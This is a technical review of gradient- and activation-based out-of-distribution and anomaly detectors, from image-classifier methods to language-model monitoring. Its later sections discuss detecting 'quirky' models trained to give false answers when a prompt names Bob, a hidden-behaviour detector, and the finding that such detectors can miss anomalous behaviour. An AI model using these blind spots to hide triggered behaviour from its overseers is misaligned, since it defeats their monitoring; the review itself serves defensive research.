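Seleznova and colleagues test gradients themselves only when they apply GradPCA to weights below the head. They ran the detector separately on each of a ResNet's four successive blocks. The table gives average AUROCs over six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Model | Default | Block 4 | Block 3 | Block 2 | Block 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 96.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 87.1% | – |
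| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 92.9% | 91.4% | 96.4% | 54.4% | 44.2% |

The best block roughly halved FPR95, from 20.2% to 10.4% on the pretrained model and from 36.8% to 19.6% on the other. The early blocks were much worse. In block 1 of the ResNet-34, OOD gradients had slightly higher projection ratios than ID gradients, which put the AUROC below chance. Seleznova and colleagues attribute the early blocks' weak results to weak NTK alignment. That agrees with the work they cite, though they did not measure alignment in these models.

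For CIFAR-100, they divided the last two blocks into nine units of two convolutional layers each. On the pretrained model, using the best unit instead of the default raised AUROC from 94.0% to 97.2% and reduced FPR95 on Places from 30% to 4%. On the ResNet-34, the best unit gave an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 86.0% for the default.

These gains are probably overstated, because Seleznova and colleagues chose the best part of each network by its results on the OOD test sets. Of the 18 units tested on the two CIFAR-100 models, only four beat the default. The average unit had an AUROC of 90.9% on the pretrained model and 76.3% on the ResNet-34, both well below the default. Even neighbouring units differed widely. In block 3 of the pretrained model, the third unit reached 97.2% and the fourth only 83.0%.

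The best location also varies with the model and dataset. For the pretrained model, it was block 4 on CIFAR-10 and a unit in block 3 on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-34, it was the other way round. Seleznova and colleagues advise users to test different layers empirically, but users can't do this without representative OOD images.

### Is it the gradient or the layer?

The block results don't establish that gradients are better than activations. A convolutional layer's gradient is a sum, over positions in the image, of outer products of the layer's input and the error signal backpropagated to it, so it includes information about the activations at that depth. PCA on the activations of block 3 might detect the same OOD images, but Seleznova and colleagues do not report that comparison. The improvement could therefore come from using an earlier layer rather than from using gradients.

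Summing the logits causes a further problem. The derivative of the sum with respect to the penultimate activations is r, the sum of the rows of W, and every gradient below the head depends on r through backpropagation. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, r tends to be small, and what is left comes from the random initial weights. A small r does no harm by itself, because the projection ratio ignores the size of the gradients, but the gradients then describe how the earlier layers affect an almost arbitrary combination of activations. If the head's weights were all initialized to zero, r would stay at zero under plain gradient descent, and the gradients below the head would contain only rounding errors.

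The high AUROCs suggest that the block tests avoided this extreme, either because r was large enough or because they used a different scalar. The largest logit would be a safer choice below the head, since its derivative with respect to the activations is the predicted class's row of W, which training makes large. The energy gradient that Wu and colleagues use has almost the same advantage. The NTK heatmaps don't show whether summed logits work, because they plot the sum of the logits' separate kernels. Below the head, that sum differs from the kernel of the summed logits, in which the gradients of different logits can cancel.

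All six OOD datasets in the block tests, which include house numbers, textures and scenes, differ greatly in content from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Seleznova and colleagues tested near-OOD detection only with the default setting. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC was 93.7% on the pretrained model and 86.3% on the ResNet-34. It is therefore still unknown whether gradients from earlier layers help detect unfamiliar objects of a familiar kind.

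### Individual images in place of class means

GradPCA-Batch computes principal components from the gradients of individual images, as in the original NTK calculation, and keeps 97% of the variance. It has to store one gradient per image, so Seleznova and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10, with up to 5,000 images.

| Model | Class means | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNetV2-50, AUROC | 96.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
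| Pretrained ResNetV2-50, FPR95 | 20.2% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch, AUROC | 92.9% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch, FPR95 | 36.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |

On the pretrained model this was better than any single block, and it did not require choosing a layer by its test results. The improvement is consistent with Wu and colleagues' comparison, in which 200 components outperformed ten class means. In both cases the larger subspace includes ordinary variation within classes, which a detector based on class means scores as anomalous. The ResNet-34 gained little, perhaps because training from scratch on CIFAR-10 had clustered its activations tightly around the class means.

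The description of GradPCA-Batch includes no change of layer. If the method also uses gradients of the summed logits with respect to the head weights, it is ordinary PCA on the penultimate activations of 5,000 images, scored by the projection ratio, so the best CIFAR-10 result in the GradPCA paper would not require gradients.

### Random seeds and label noise

Seleznova and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. The networks had nearly the same accuracy, and GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 86.2% to 89.8%. Results on individual datasets varied more, with an FPR95 on SVHN of 37% for one seed and 65% for another. A difference of a few points between two detectors on a single trained network may therefore be due to the seed.

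In a second experiment, they replaced a share of the training labels with random ones before training the same type of network. The network's accuracy and GradPCA's AUROC both fell steadily.

| Label noise | Test accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 76.3% |
| 40% | 53% | 64.9% |
| 60% | 30% | 58.0% |
| 80% | 12% | 49.6% |

This is expected if GradPCA depends on NTK alignment, since random labels give the kernel no consistent class structure to align with. But noisy labels also make the activations worse, and if GradPCA computes its class means from the same labels, those means mix images of different classes. Almost any detector that relies on class structure could decline in the same way. Measuring each network's alignment and running an activation detector alongside GradPCA would help separate these explanations, but the experiment included neither.

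## SCOD and the sketched Lanczos score: gradient subspaces from curvature

GradPCA takes its subspace from the differences between classes. Other researchers arrived at a gradient subspace through Bayesian statistics, by asking how much a prediction depends on which weights training happened to produce. A large network has more weights than its training data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. If these settings give different outputs for a new input, the training data does not determine the prediction.

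A deep ensemble measures this disagreement directly by training several networks from different random seeds. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) estimates it from a single trained network, and SCOD and the sketched Lanczos score build on that idea.

### Curvature as a covariance of gradients

Take a network with one output, such as one that predicts an angle, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the output for training image i. A small change v to the weights changes that output by about gᵢ·v. The sum of the squared changes over the training set is vᵀGv, where

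G = ∑ᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

This is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix for a squared-error loss. Dividing it by the number of images gives the uncentred covariance matrix S from the theory of subspace detection, with the gradient as the feature map. Its top eigenvectors are therefore the uncentred principal components of the gradients. Moving the weights along a vector v in its null space leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order.

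With several outputs, the matrix becomes G = ∑ᵢ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ. Each row of Jᵢ is the gradient of one output, and Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a softmax classifier, Hᵢ = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which doesn't depend on the label. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights change, is then G divided by the number of images.

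The factor Hᵢ makes the subspace depend more on training images the network is unsure about. In a two-class network with a single logit, Hᵢ equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an image at p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99. Hᵢ also removes the gradient of the sum of the logits from the curvature matrix, because adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the loss. GradPCA probably uses this gradient by default on ImageNet-1K.

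Madras and colleagues used the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) gives as the reason for replacing it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative.

### From the Laplace approximation to a projection

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the training data. The exact result is out of reach for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance

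Σ = (G + αI)⁻¹.

A small α means a weak prior, which lets the weights vary widely unless the data constrain them. If g is the gradient for a new input, the variance of its output is about gᵀΣg. Let vᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G. Multiplying the variance by α, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs, gives

α gᵀΣg = ∑ᵢ α/(λᵢ + α) · (vᵢ·g)².

As α approaches zero, the factor α/(λᵢ + α) goes to 0 for every positive eigenvalue and stays at 1 for every zero eigenvalue. This leaves the squared length of the part of g outside the range of G, which is the squared PCA residual with the origin at zero.

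Suppose a network has two weights, G is diagonal with entries 100 and 0, and a new input has the gradient (3, 4). With α = 1, the sum is 9/101 + 16 = 16.09. With α = 0.01, it is 16.001, and as α approaches 0, it approaches 16.

In practice, the eigenvalues fall off gradually, so α acts as a soft cut-off between the directions that count and those that don't. The detectors also need a hard cut-off at the top k eigenvectors, to save memory and because a test on the full range of G would flag nearly every new ID image.

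Madras and colleagues dropped the eigenvalue weights and scored inputs by the length of the part of g outside the span of the top eigenvectors. They proved that this length is proportional to the standard deviation of the linearised output when the network's weights move at random in the remaining directions. They also trained twenty networks on each of four small tabular datasets, and the correlation between the score and the networks' disagreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

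The NTK leads to the same score. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, linearise the trained network, start several copies from randomly perturbed weights and train each one. Gradient descent moves the weights only along training gradients, so any part of the perturbation outside their span survives, and the fitted copies differ only there. For a squared-error loss, their predictions follow a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel. If the columns of F are the training gradients, the variance without observation noise is proportional to

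gᵀg − gᵀF(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀg.

The matrix F(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ projects onto the span of the training gradients, so this is again the squared length of the part of g outside that span. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) sample weights directly from the null space of G, including for vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, do the opposite and let the weights vary only along the top eigenvectors. They want calibrated error bars, and on a dataset of concrete strengths, three directions out of about a million were enough for 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out data. The method would be a poor OOD detector, because an input whose gradient is perpendicular to those three directions would get no uncertainty.

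### SCOD: one pass with random projections

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced SCOD, which keeps the eigenvalue weights. It finds the eigenvectors as follows:

1. For each training image, run one backward pass per output to get the factors of its Fisher matrix.
2. Multiply that matrix by two small random matrices, one factor at a time so that the full matrix never exists in memory, and add the results to a running total.
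3. After one pass over the data, recover the top k eigenvectors from the totals.

The method relies on the matrix having low rank. For example, multiplying a rank-two matrix by two random vectors almost always gives two vectors that span its range. When the eigenvalues fall off fast, somewhat more than k random vectors capture the top k directions well. SCOD uses at least 6k + 4 random vectors.

TaxiNet, the largest network in the experiments, has 11.2 million weights and estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on the wing. With k = 7, SCOD needs 46 vectors, which take up about 2 gigabytes, and it processed 30,000 images in under half an hour.

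The table gives AUROCs for the full network, for a version restricted to the last layers, and for three baselines. "Entropy" is the entropy of the softmax output, which regression networks don't have.

| ID data | OOD data | SCOD | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | Deep ensemble | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines (regression) | White wines | 96.6% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 87.0% | – |
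| Rotated digit 2 (regression) | Other angles and digits | 90.9% | 95.2% | 67.7% | 78.8% | – |
| TaxiNet, clear mornings (regression) | Other weather and times | 99.5% | 100% | 84.2% | 100% | – |
| Digits 0 and 1 | Other digits, clothing | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9, clothing | 96.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | Tiny ImageNet | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.9% | – | 92.2% |

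SCOD is most useful for regression, where there is no softmax confidence to use instead. For classification it gains at most about a point over entropy and takes much longer to run. On CIFAR-10, even with only five outputs, the full version took 141 milliseconds per image and the last-layer version 57, compared with 11 for the network alone.

The best choice of layers again depended on the OOD data. When Sharma and colleagues used the other five CIFAR-10 classes as OOD data, the final linear layer alone worked best, probably because the network had learned all ten classes. For SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, the best setting used more than the final layer but less than the whole network.

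SCOD also applies the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ to the gradients of the new input. With a single logit, this factor multiplies the whole score by p(1 − p), although Sharma and colleagues write that they do not directly use the network's output uncertainty. An unfamiliar image that the network labels with 99.9% probability therefore scores about 250 times lower than one with the same logit gradient and a probability of 50%. SCOD can miss the confident errors that OOD detection is supposed to catch.

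### The sketched Lanczos score: more eigenvectors in the same memory

Storing k eigenvectors takes k times the memory of the network, which limits k for large networks. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, compress the vectors. They start from the Lanczos algorithm:

1. Choose a random vector of length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector by G, using automatic differentiation.
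3. Subtract the components along the last two vectors, rescale the result to length one and return to step 2.

As in power iteration, the multiplications amplify the components along the top eigenvectors, and after k rounds the vectors approximately span the space of those eigenvectors. The vectors would all be perpendicular in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors pull later ones back towards eigenvectors the algorithm has already found. The usual remedy is to make each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory.

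The sketched version compresses each vector as soon as the Lanczos algorithm produces it. It flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a Fourier transform and keeps a random selection of s entries, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. It makes the compressed vectors perpendicular only at the end. For a new input, it computes the exact squared length of the output gradients and subtracts the squared length of their projection, which it estimates from the compressed vectors. Unlike SCOD, it doesn't weight these gradients by p.

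For a ResNet with 272,378 weights, each vector shrinks to 10,000 numbers, so 81 compressed vectors take up about as much space as three uncompressed ones. This doesn't count the random sign per weight that the detector also needs. Preparation takes longer than with SCOD because each of the 81 rounds requires a separate pass over the data.

The error that compression adds to the score is bounded by a fraction of the gradient's whole squared length, but the score measures only the part outside the subspace. When that part is small, the error can be larger than the score. If the whole squared length is 100 and the part outside contributes 1, an error of 2% can put the score anywhere between −1 and 3.

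The extra directions still helped more than the noise hurt in most tests. All the detectors in this table except the deep ensemble had enough memory for three uncompressed vectors, and the ensemble had three networks. The figures are AUROCs.

| ID data | OOD data | Sketched Lanczos | SCOD | Local ensembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 26% | 27% | 27% | 94% |
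| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 94% | 84% | 80% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 76% | 68% | 67% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| CelebA faces | Food-101 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA faces | Faces with glasses, beards or moustaches | 72% | 68% | 67% | 63% |

With memory for ten vectors, SCOD's AUROC on SVHN rose to 75% and the sketched score stayed at 76%, so compression mainly helps when memory is tight. The eigenvalue weights hardly matter. On the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, a Laplace score that uses them had the same AUROCs as a plain projection, to the nearest percentage point.

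Miani and colleagues also tested a Swin transformer with 197 million weights, trained on ImageNet without ten of its classes. SCOD could not run on this model because it holds the gradients of all outputs in memory at once, which would take nearly 800 gigabytes. The sketched score's AUROC on the unseen classes ranged from 37% for odometers to 83% for volcanoes. They left out two of the ten classes and five of the nineteen CIFAR-10 corruptions because no method reached 50% on them.

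The experiments don't include any softmax or logit score, on the grounds that CelebA images have several labels. That objection doesn't apply to the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Liu and Qin measured an AUROC of 91.3% for the largest softmax probability on a larger ResNet, so 76% is not impressive for a method that needs a backward pass for every output.

### Length against ratio

SCOD and the sketched Lanczos score measure an absolute length, while GradPCA divides by the length of the gradient. The two can rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders:

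| Input | Gradient length | Length outside the subspace | Squared length outside | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 3 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Q | 2 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 0.44 |

P is the more unusual input by absolute length, but Q is more unusual by ratio. If the unconstrained weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the network's output varies by 0.3 for P and 0.18 for Q. The length is therefore useful for estimating how far off a prediction could be. But Q's gradient looks much less like a training gradient, and P may just be an ordinary image to which the network is sensitive.

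Short gradients may explain the 26% result on Fashion-MNIST. That network has 20 hidden units whose activation function flattens out for strong inputs, and pictures of clothing have more bright pixels than digits do. Units in the flat range would shorten the gradients and lower the score, though Miani and colleagues did not test this. A Laplace approximation that treats each weight separately reached 94%. Clothing often covers pixels near the border that are black in every digit. The weights attached to those pixels have no curvature, so this approximation can give them far more influence than weights that the data constrain even weakly.

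In other work, length helps. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trace of the loss Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, was about 27,000 on ID data, 47,000 on near-OOD data and 61,000 on far-OOD data for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the outputs are more sensitive on OOD inputs, and uses the trace of the Fisher matrix to connect activation length with output uncertainty. For the head alone, that trace is ‖z‖² · ∑ₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), whose two factors can conflict, as they do in ExGrad.

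Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, drop the subspace and use the squared length of the whole gradient. They argue that most eigenvalues of a large network are so small that the prior dominates, which makes Σ nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. On a small language model that classifies newsgroup posts, this score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with a curvature score fitted to all topics. Curvature scores fitted to a single group of topics correlated less well with the all-topics score, at 0.92 to 0.96. The ranking from an absolute score can therefore depend mostly on the length of the gradient and little on the subspace.

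None of this shows whether dividing by length would improve SCOD. The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who compute the curvature of the energy score with respect to the activations. Dividing the activations by their length raised AUROC from 89.7% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 87.8% to 62.2% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. They attribute the drop to the loss of length information. But the division also shrinks every logit, which flattens the softmax, and that alone could have caused the drop. With the same division, the AUROC of the largest softmax probability, whose ranking is less sensitive to such shrinking, stayed at about 87%.

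### Curvature or class means

Seleznova and colleagues use NTK alignment to justify class means, but the curvature methods don't require that alignment. These methods find the subspace without labels and work for regression, where there are no classes to average over. They also include ordinary variation within classes, which averaging removes, and they cover every output instead of one chosen scalar.

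These advantages depend on keeping enough directions. The three eigenvectors kept for CIFAR-10 are fewer than the nine directions that the differences between ten class means can span, and far fewer than the 200 that Wu and colleagues needed for a small residual on ID images. Covering every output also takes 1,000 backward passes per image for a classifier with 1,000 classes, compared with one for GradPCA.

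Restricting the method to the head removes most of the cost. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes last-layer versions of the Laplace approximation as the most practical. But for a regression network with one output, the gradient with respect to the head's weights is just the activation vector z, and the variance becomes

zᵀ(∑ᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹z.

This is a Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate activations, measured from zero instead of from the mean and with α added to every eigenvalue.

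## Anomaly detection in language models: activations against gradient-based attributions

Language models have too many classes for the number of classes to keep the rank of their activations or gradients low. At each position in a text, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary that is usually larger than its hidden layer. Mistral 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations at each position. Neural collapse would confine these activations to at most 31,999 dimensions, which is no restriction in a space of 4,096. The head has more rows than columns, so it need not have a null space either.

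Collapse also assumes that each input has one right label. Many different words can follow "She opened the", so contexts don't divide neatly into classes with one mean each. GradPCA could treat every token as a class, but the head of Mistral 7B has 131 million weights, and storing one mean gradient per token would take about 17 terabytes.

Language models also provide more vectors for a detector to use. An image classifier has one vector of penultimate activations per image, but a language model has one vector per layer for every token, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 vectors in Mistral's 32 layers. The full parameter gradient of a model with eight billion weights takes 32 gigabytes per prompt at four bytes per number.

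Activations can still have low rank if the trusted prompts are all of one kind. But a low measured rank may only reflect a small sample, because N prompts span at most N − 1 dimensions after centring. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) had little data compared with the number of activations, so for one of their scores they projected everything onto the range of the trusted covariance matrix. This removes the component that a PCA residual would measure.

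### Models that answer differently for Bob

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs on which a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks ordinary. Johnston and colleagues tested it on "quirky" models, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI introduced in 2023. They finetuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. If a prompt named Alice, the training label was the true answer, and if it named Bob, the label came from a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes also gives the true answer.

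The detector learned only from Alice prompts in the easiest quarter of the questions. It then had to separate Alice prompts from Bob prompts in the hardest quarter, without mistaking difficulty for an anomaly. In the original version, it could do this by recognising the word "Alice", and the average AUROC was 95%, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested on names that the detector had not seen. This made detection harder on most tasks.

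The set-up still makes detection easier in one respect, because the model, unlike the detector, was trained on Bob prompts and had to distinguish them from Alice prompts to match its training labels. Nothing in an ordinary image classifier's training requires it to represent OOD images differently.

### From gradients to attributions

The team compared activations with attributions, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. The contribution of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) is the amount by which the answer would change if the head's output a were replaced by its average ā. Attribution patching approximates this with a gradient:

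effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∂s/∂a,

where s is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". One backward pass gives the estimate for every head.

Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), its average output is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0, 2). The estimated effect is zero, although the first number is three times its usual value, because that number doesn't affect the answer. With a gradient of (0.5, 2), the effect would be −1. Attributions therefore don't reflect unusual activations that have no influence on the answer, which are the ones null-space detectors are designed to find.

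Unlike those of GradPCA and SCOD, this feature map is small and uses gradients with respect to activations rather than weights. Mistral has 32 attention heads per layer, so each layer gives 32 attributions, compared with 4,096 activations. The experiments therefore don't test the argument that gradients help because they have more dimensions.

The team also tried several other features. "Probe shift" estimates how much the same replacements would harm a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. Sparse autoencoders represent the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

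### Scoring with and without the test batch

"Online" scores use only the trusted prompts. They include the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. "Offline" scores also use the unlabelled test prompts as a batch.

The spectral score, quantum entropy, is offline. It rescales the space so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, then computes the principal components of the rescaled test data. The test data differ from the trusted data in directions where the rescaled test data have a variance well above 1. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the top component.

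A calculation shows why the batch helps. Suppose half the test prompts are anomalous, and the anomalies are shifted by 6 units along one of 4,096 rescaled directions. The shift adds 36 to an anomaly's squared Mahalanobis distance. But ordinary prompts have squared distances of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, so Mahalanobis distance gives an AUROC of only about 61%. In the test batch, the variance is 10 along the shifted direction and 1 along the others. PCA therefore finds the shifted direction, and distance along it separates the two groups almost perfectly.

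The advantage depends on having many anomalies of the same kind, as in these tests, where every Bob prompt for a task follows the same rule. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new type.

### Average results

Johnston and colleagues report these average AUROCs over the tasks:

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 81.6% | 74.1% |
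| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 93.6% | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the two feature maps have nearly the same online scores. The earlier EleutherAI update gives different averages for the Mahalanobis distance, 87.1% for activations and 80.5% for attributions, which reverses the order. A gap of about one point is therefore no reason to prefer either feature map. The gap is larger for quantum entropy, where the best version with attributions reached 84.0% on Mistral, almost ten points below activations.

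Neither source tests a PCA residual or a projection ratio. The closest test restricts a Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components of the activations, which lowered the average on Mistral from 87.1% to 79.6%. The low-variance directions that a residual would use evidently contain useful information here, as they do in image classifiers.

### Results by task

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives Mahalanobis AUROCs on Mistral from the EleutherAI update, with scores combined across layers.

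| Task | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 99.3% |
| Multiplication | 100% | 87.6% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 81.5% |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 98.8% | 66.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.8% | 90.8% |

Activations were almost perfect on four of these tasks and close to chance on the fifth, where attributions did well. Simple combinations of the two did not do well on all five, although a detector that used both should in principle be able to. Joining the two vectors before scoring gave 99.7% on hemispheres and 46.8% on sentence pairs. The activations probably dominated the joint vector because there are many more of them than attributions. Averaging the two scores gave 85.1% and 90.9% on the same two tasks. Both combinations had a lower overall average than activations alone.

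Changing the score or re-expressing the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with those of a sparse-autoencoder score. The correlation with the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60, so attributions provide some different information, although they performed worse overall.

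On Llama, detection worked only for arithmetic. The average over all detectors was about 90% or higher on every arithmetic task and no higher than 53% on any other task. This is partly because Llama did not properly learn Bob's behaviour on three of the tasks, so there was little to detect. But it did learn that behaviour for city populations and sentiment, where the averages were still only 49% and 53%. On sentiment, probe shift reached 74% with the local outlier factor, compared with 49% for activations.

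The best explanation for these differences is the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were one exception. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", so a detector trained on the easy questions could mistake an ordinary "false" for an anomaly.

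Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may suit low-stakes uses, but that no detector works across all models and tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* draws the more worrying conclusion from its Llama results that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors miss. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority. Its short summary, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, states that no attribution method consistently beat the activation-only baselines.

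### Eigenvalues without a subspace

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, apply spectral methods to activations while the model writes its answer. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, develops the method further in a thesis. It has four steps:

1. At each token, join the activations of several layers into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors of the most recent tokens into a matrix and find the eigenvalues of its covariance.
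3. Summarise the eigenvalues in 22 statistics, such as their entropy, the gaps between them and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of pure noise.
4. Feed the sequence of statistics to a small recurrent network, which classifies the answer as normal or anomalous.

EigenTrack measures how activations spread out within one text, not whether they lie where ordinary activations lie. It uses the eigenvalues and discards the eigenvectors, so it is not a subspace test. Suppose one window contains the activations (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and another contains (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Both have the eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0, so the 22 statistics can't distinguish them, although a projection onto the first window's subspace would separate them completely.

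The method is based on the theory that activations become more like noise when a model hallucinates (states falsehoods as fact) or receives unfamiliar input. The measurements only partly support this. Hallucinated answers had higher entropy, as predicted, but also larger leading eigenvalues, which Ettori elsewhere interprets as a sign of structure. Both can happen if the total variance rises, because the sum of the leading eigenvalues isn't divided by it.

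For OOD detection, Ettori and colleagues used general web questions as ID data and questions about European law as OOD data. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, EigenTrack's AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN, a method based on softmax scores, 92.0% for a cosine distance and 89.0% for energy. But they trained EigenTrack's classifier on labelled anomalies, while the other detectors used none. The 0.3-point advantage over ODIN is small given this extra information, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise legal questions.

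The hallucination test has a similar problem. The "hallucinated" answers came from asking a question unrelated to the passage in the prompt, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the mismatch. EigenTrack reached 89.4% on the same model, about two points above the next best method.

### GradSafe: gradients of a fixed reply

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses parameter gradients to detect prompts that ask a chatbot for harmful content. It appends the reply "Sure" to each prompt and takes the gradient of the model's loss on that reply, so every prompt has the same target. The reference data are only two unsafe and two safe prompts.

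They split the gradient matrices of Llama-2 7B into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or a column, and average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts in each slice. They keep a slice if the unsafe prompts' average cosine similarity to this mean gradient exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts must have a negative average similarity in every slice they keep. About 200,000 slices pass, and a new prompt's score is its average similarity across them.

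Using only the selected slices instead of the whole gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 63.3% to 75.5% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Llama Guard, a version of the same model finetuned on about 10,000 examples, scored 63.5%.

The choice of reply matters too. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts where guessing would score about 44%, "Sure" scored 93.6%, "I'm sorry" 91.4% and the neutral "I" 68.7%. The score with "Sure" fell to 57.4% when the team used a version of Llama-2 without safety training. This supports their explanation that the shared gradient pattern comes from the pressure to undo safety training. The pattern is therefore specific to harmful requests, so there is no reason to expect GradSafe to react to other unusual inputs.

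GradSafe resembles the class-mean version of Wu and colleagues' method, with "unsafe" as the class. The *GradSafe* paper compares its method with moderation services and other language models, but not with a detector that uses activations from the same four prompts. A successor, *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025), ignores the sign of the similarity on the grounds that the signed version is error-prone.

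### Comparisons from 2026

No 2026 study appears to compare activations with parameter gradients for unsupervised anomaly detection on the same language model. New detectors still tend to use one or the other. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then scores new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. This score is a reconstruction error, like the PCA residual, but the reconstruction comes from a whole language model instead of a flat subspace.

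In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) compare the gradients of a fixed reply with average gradients for questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A small network trained on these similarities predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 78% to 86% across eleven models. They argue that gradients complement activations because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. But the baselines they highlight use confidence or repeated sampling, so these comparisons can't show that gradients work better than activations.

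*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) is the closest direct comparison. Drechsel and Herbold tested activations, gradients with respect to activations and gradients with respect to weights on ten language models and 15 tasks. With each method, they tried to find a concept specified in advance, such as whether a pronoun is male or female, and then use it to change the model's output. Activations worked best for detecting the concept and gradients for changing the output.

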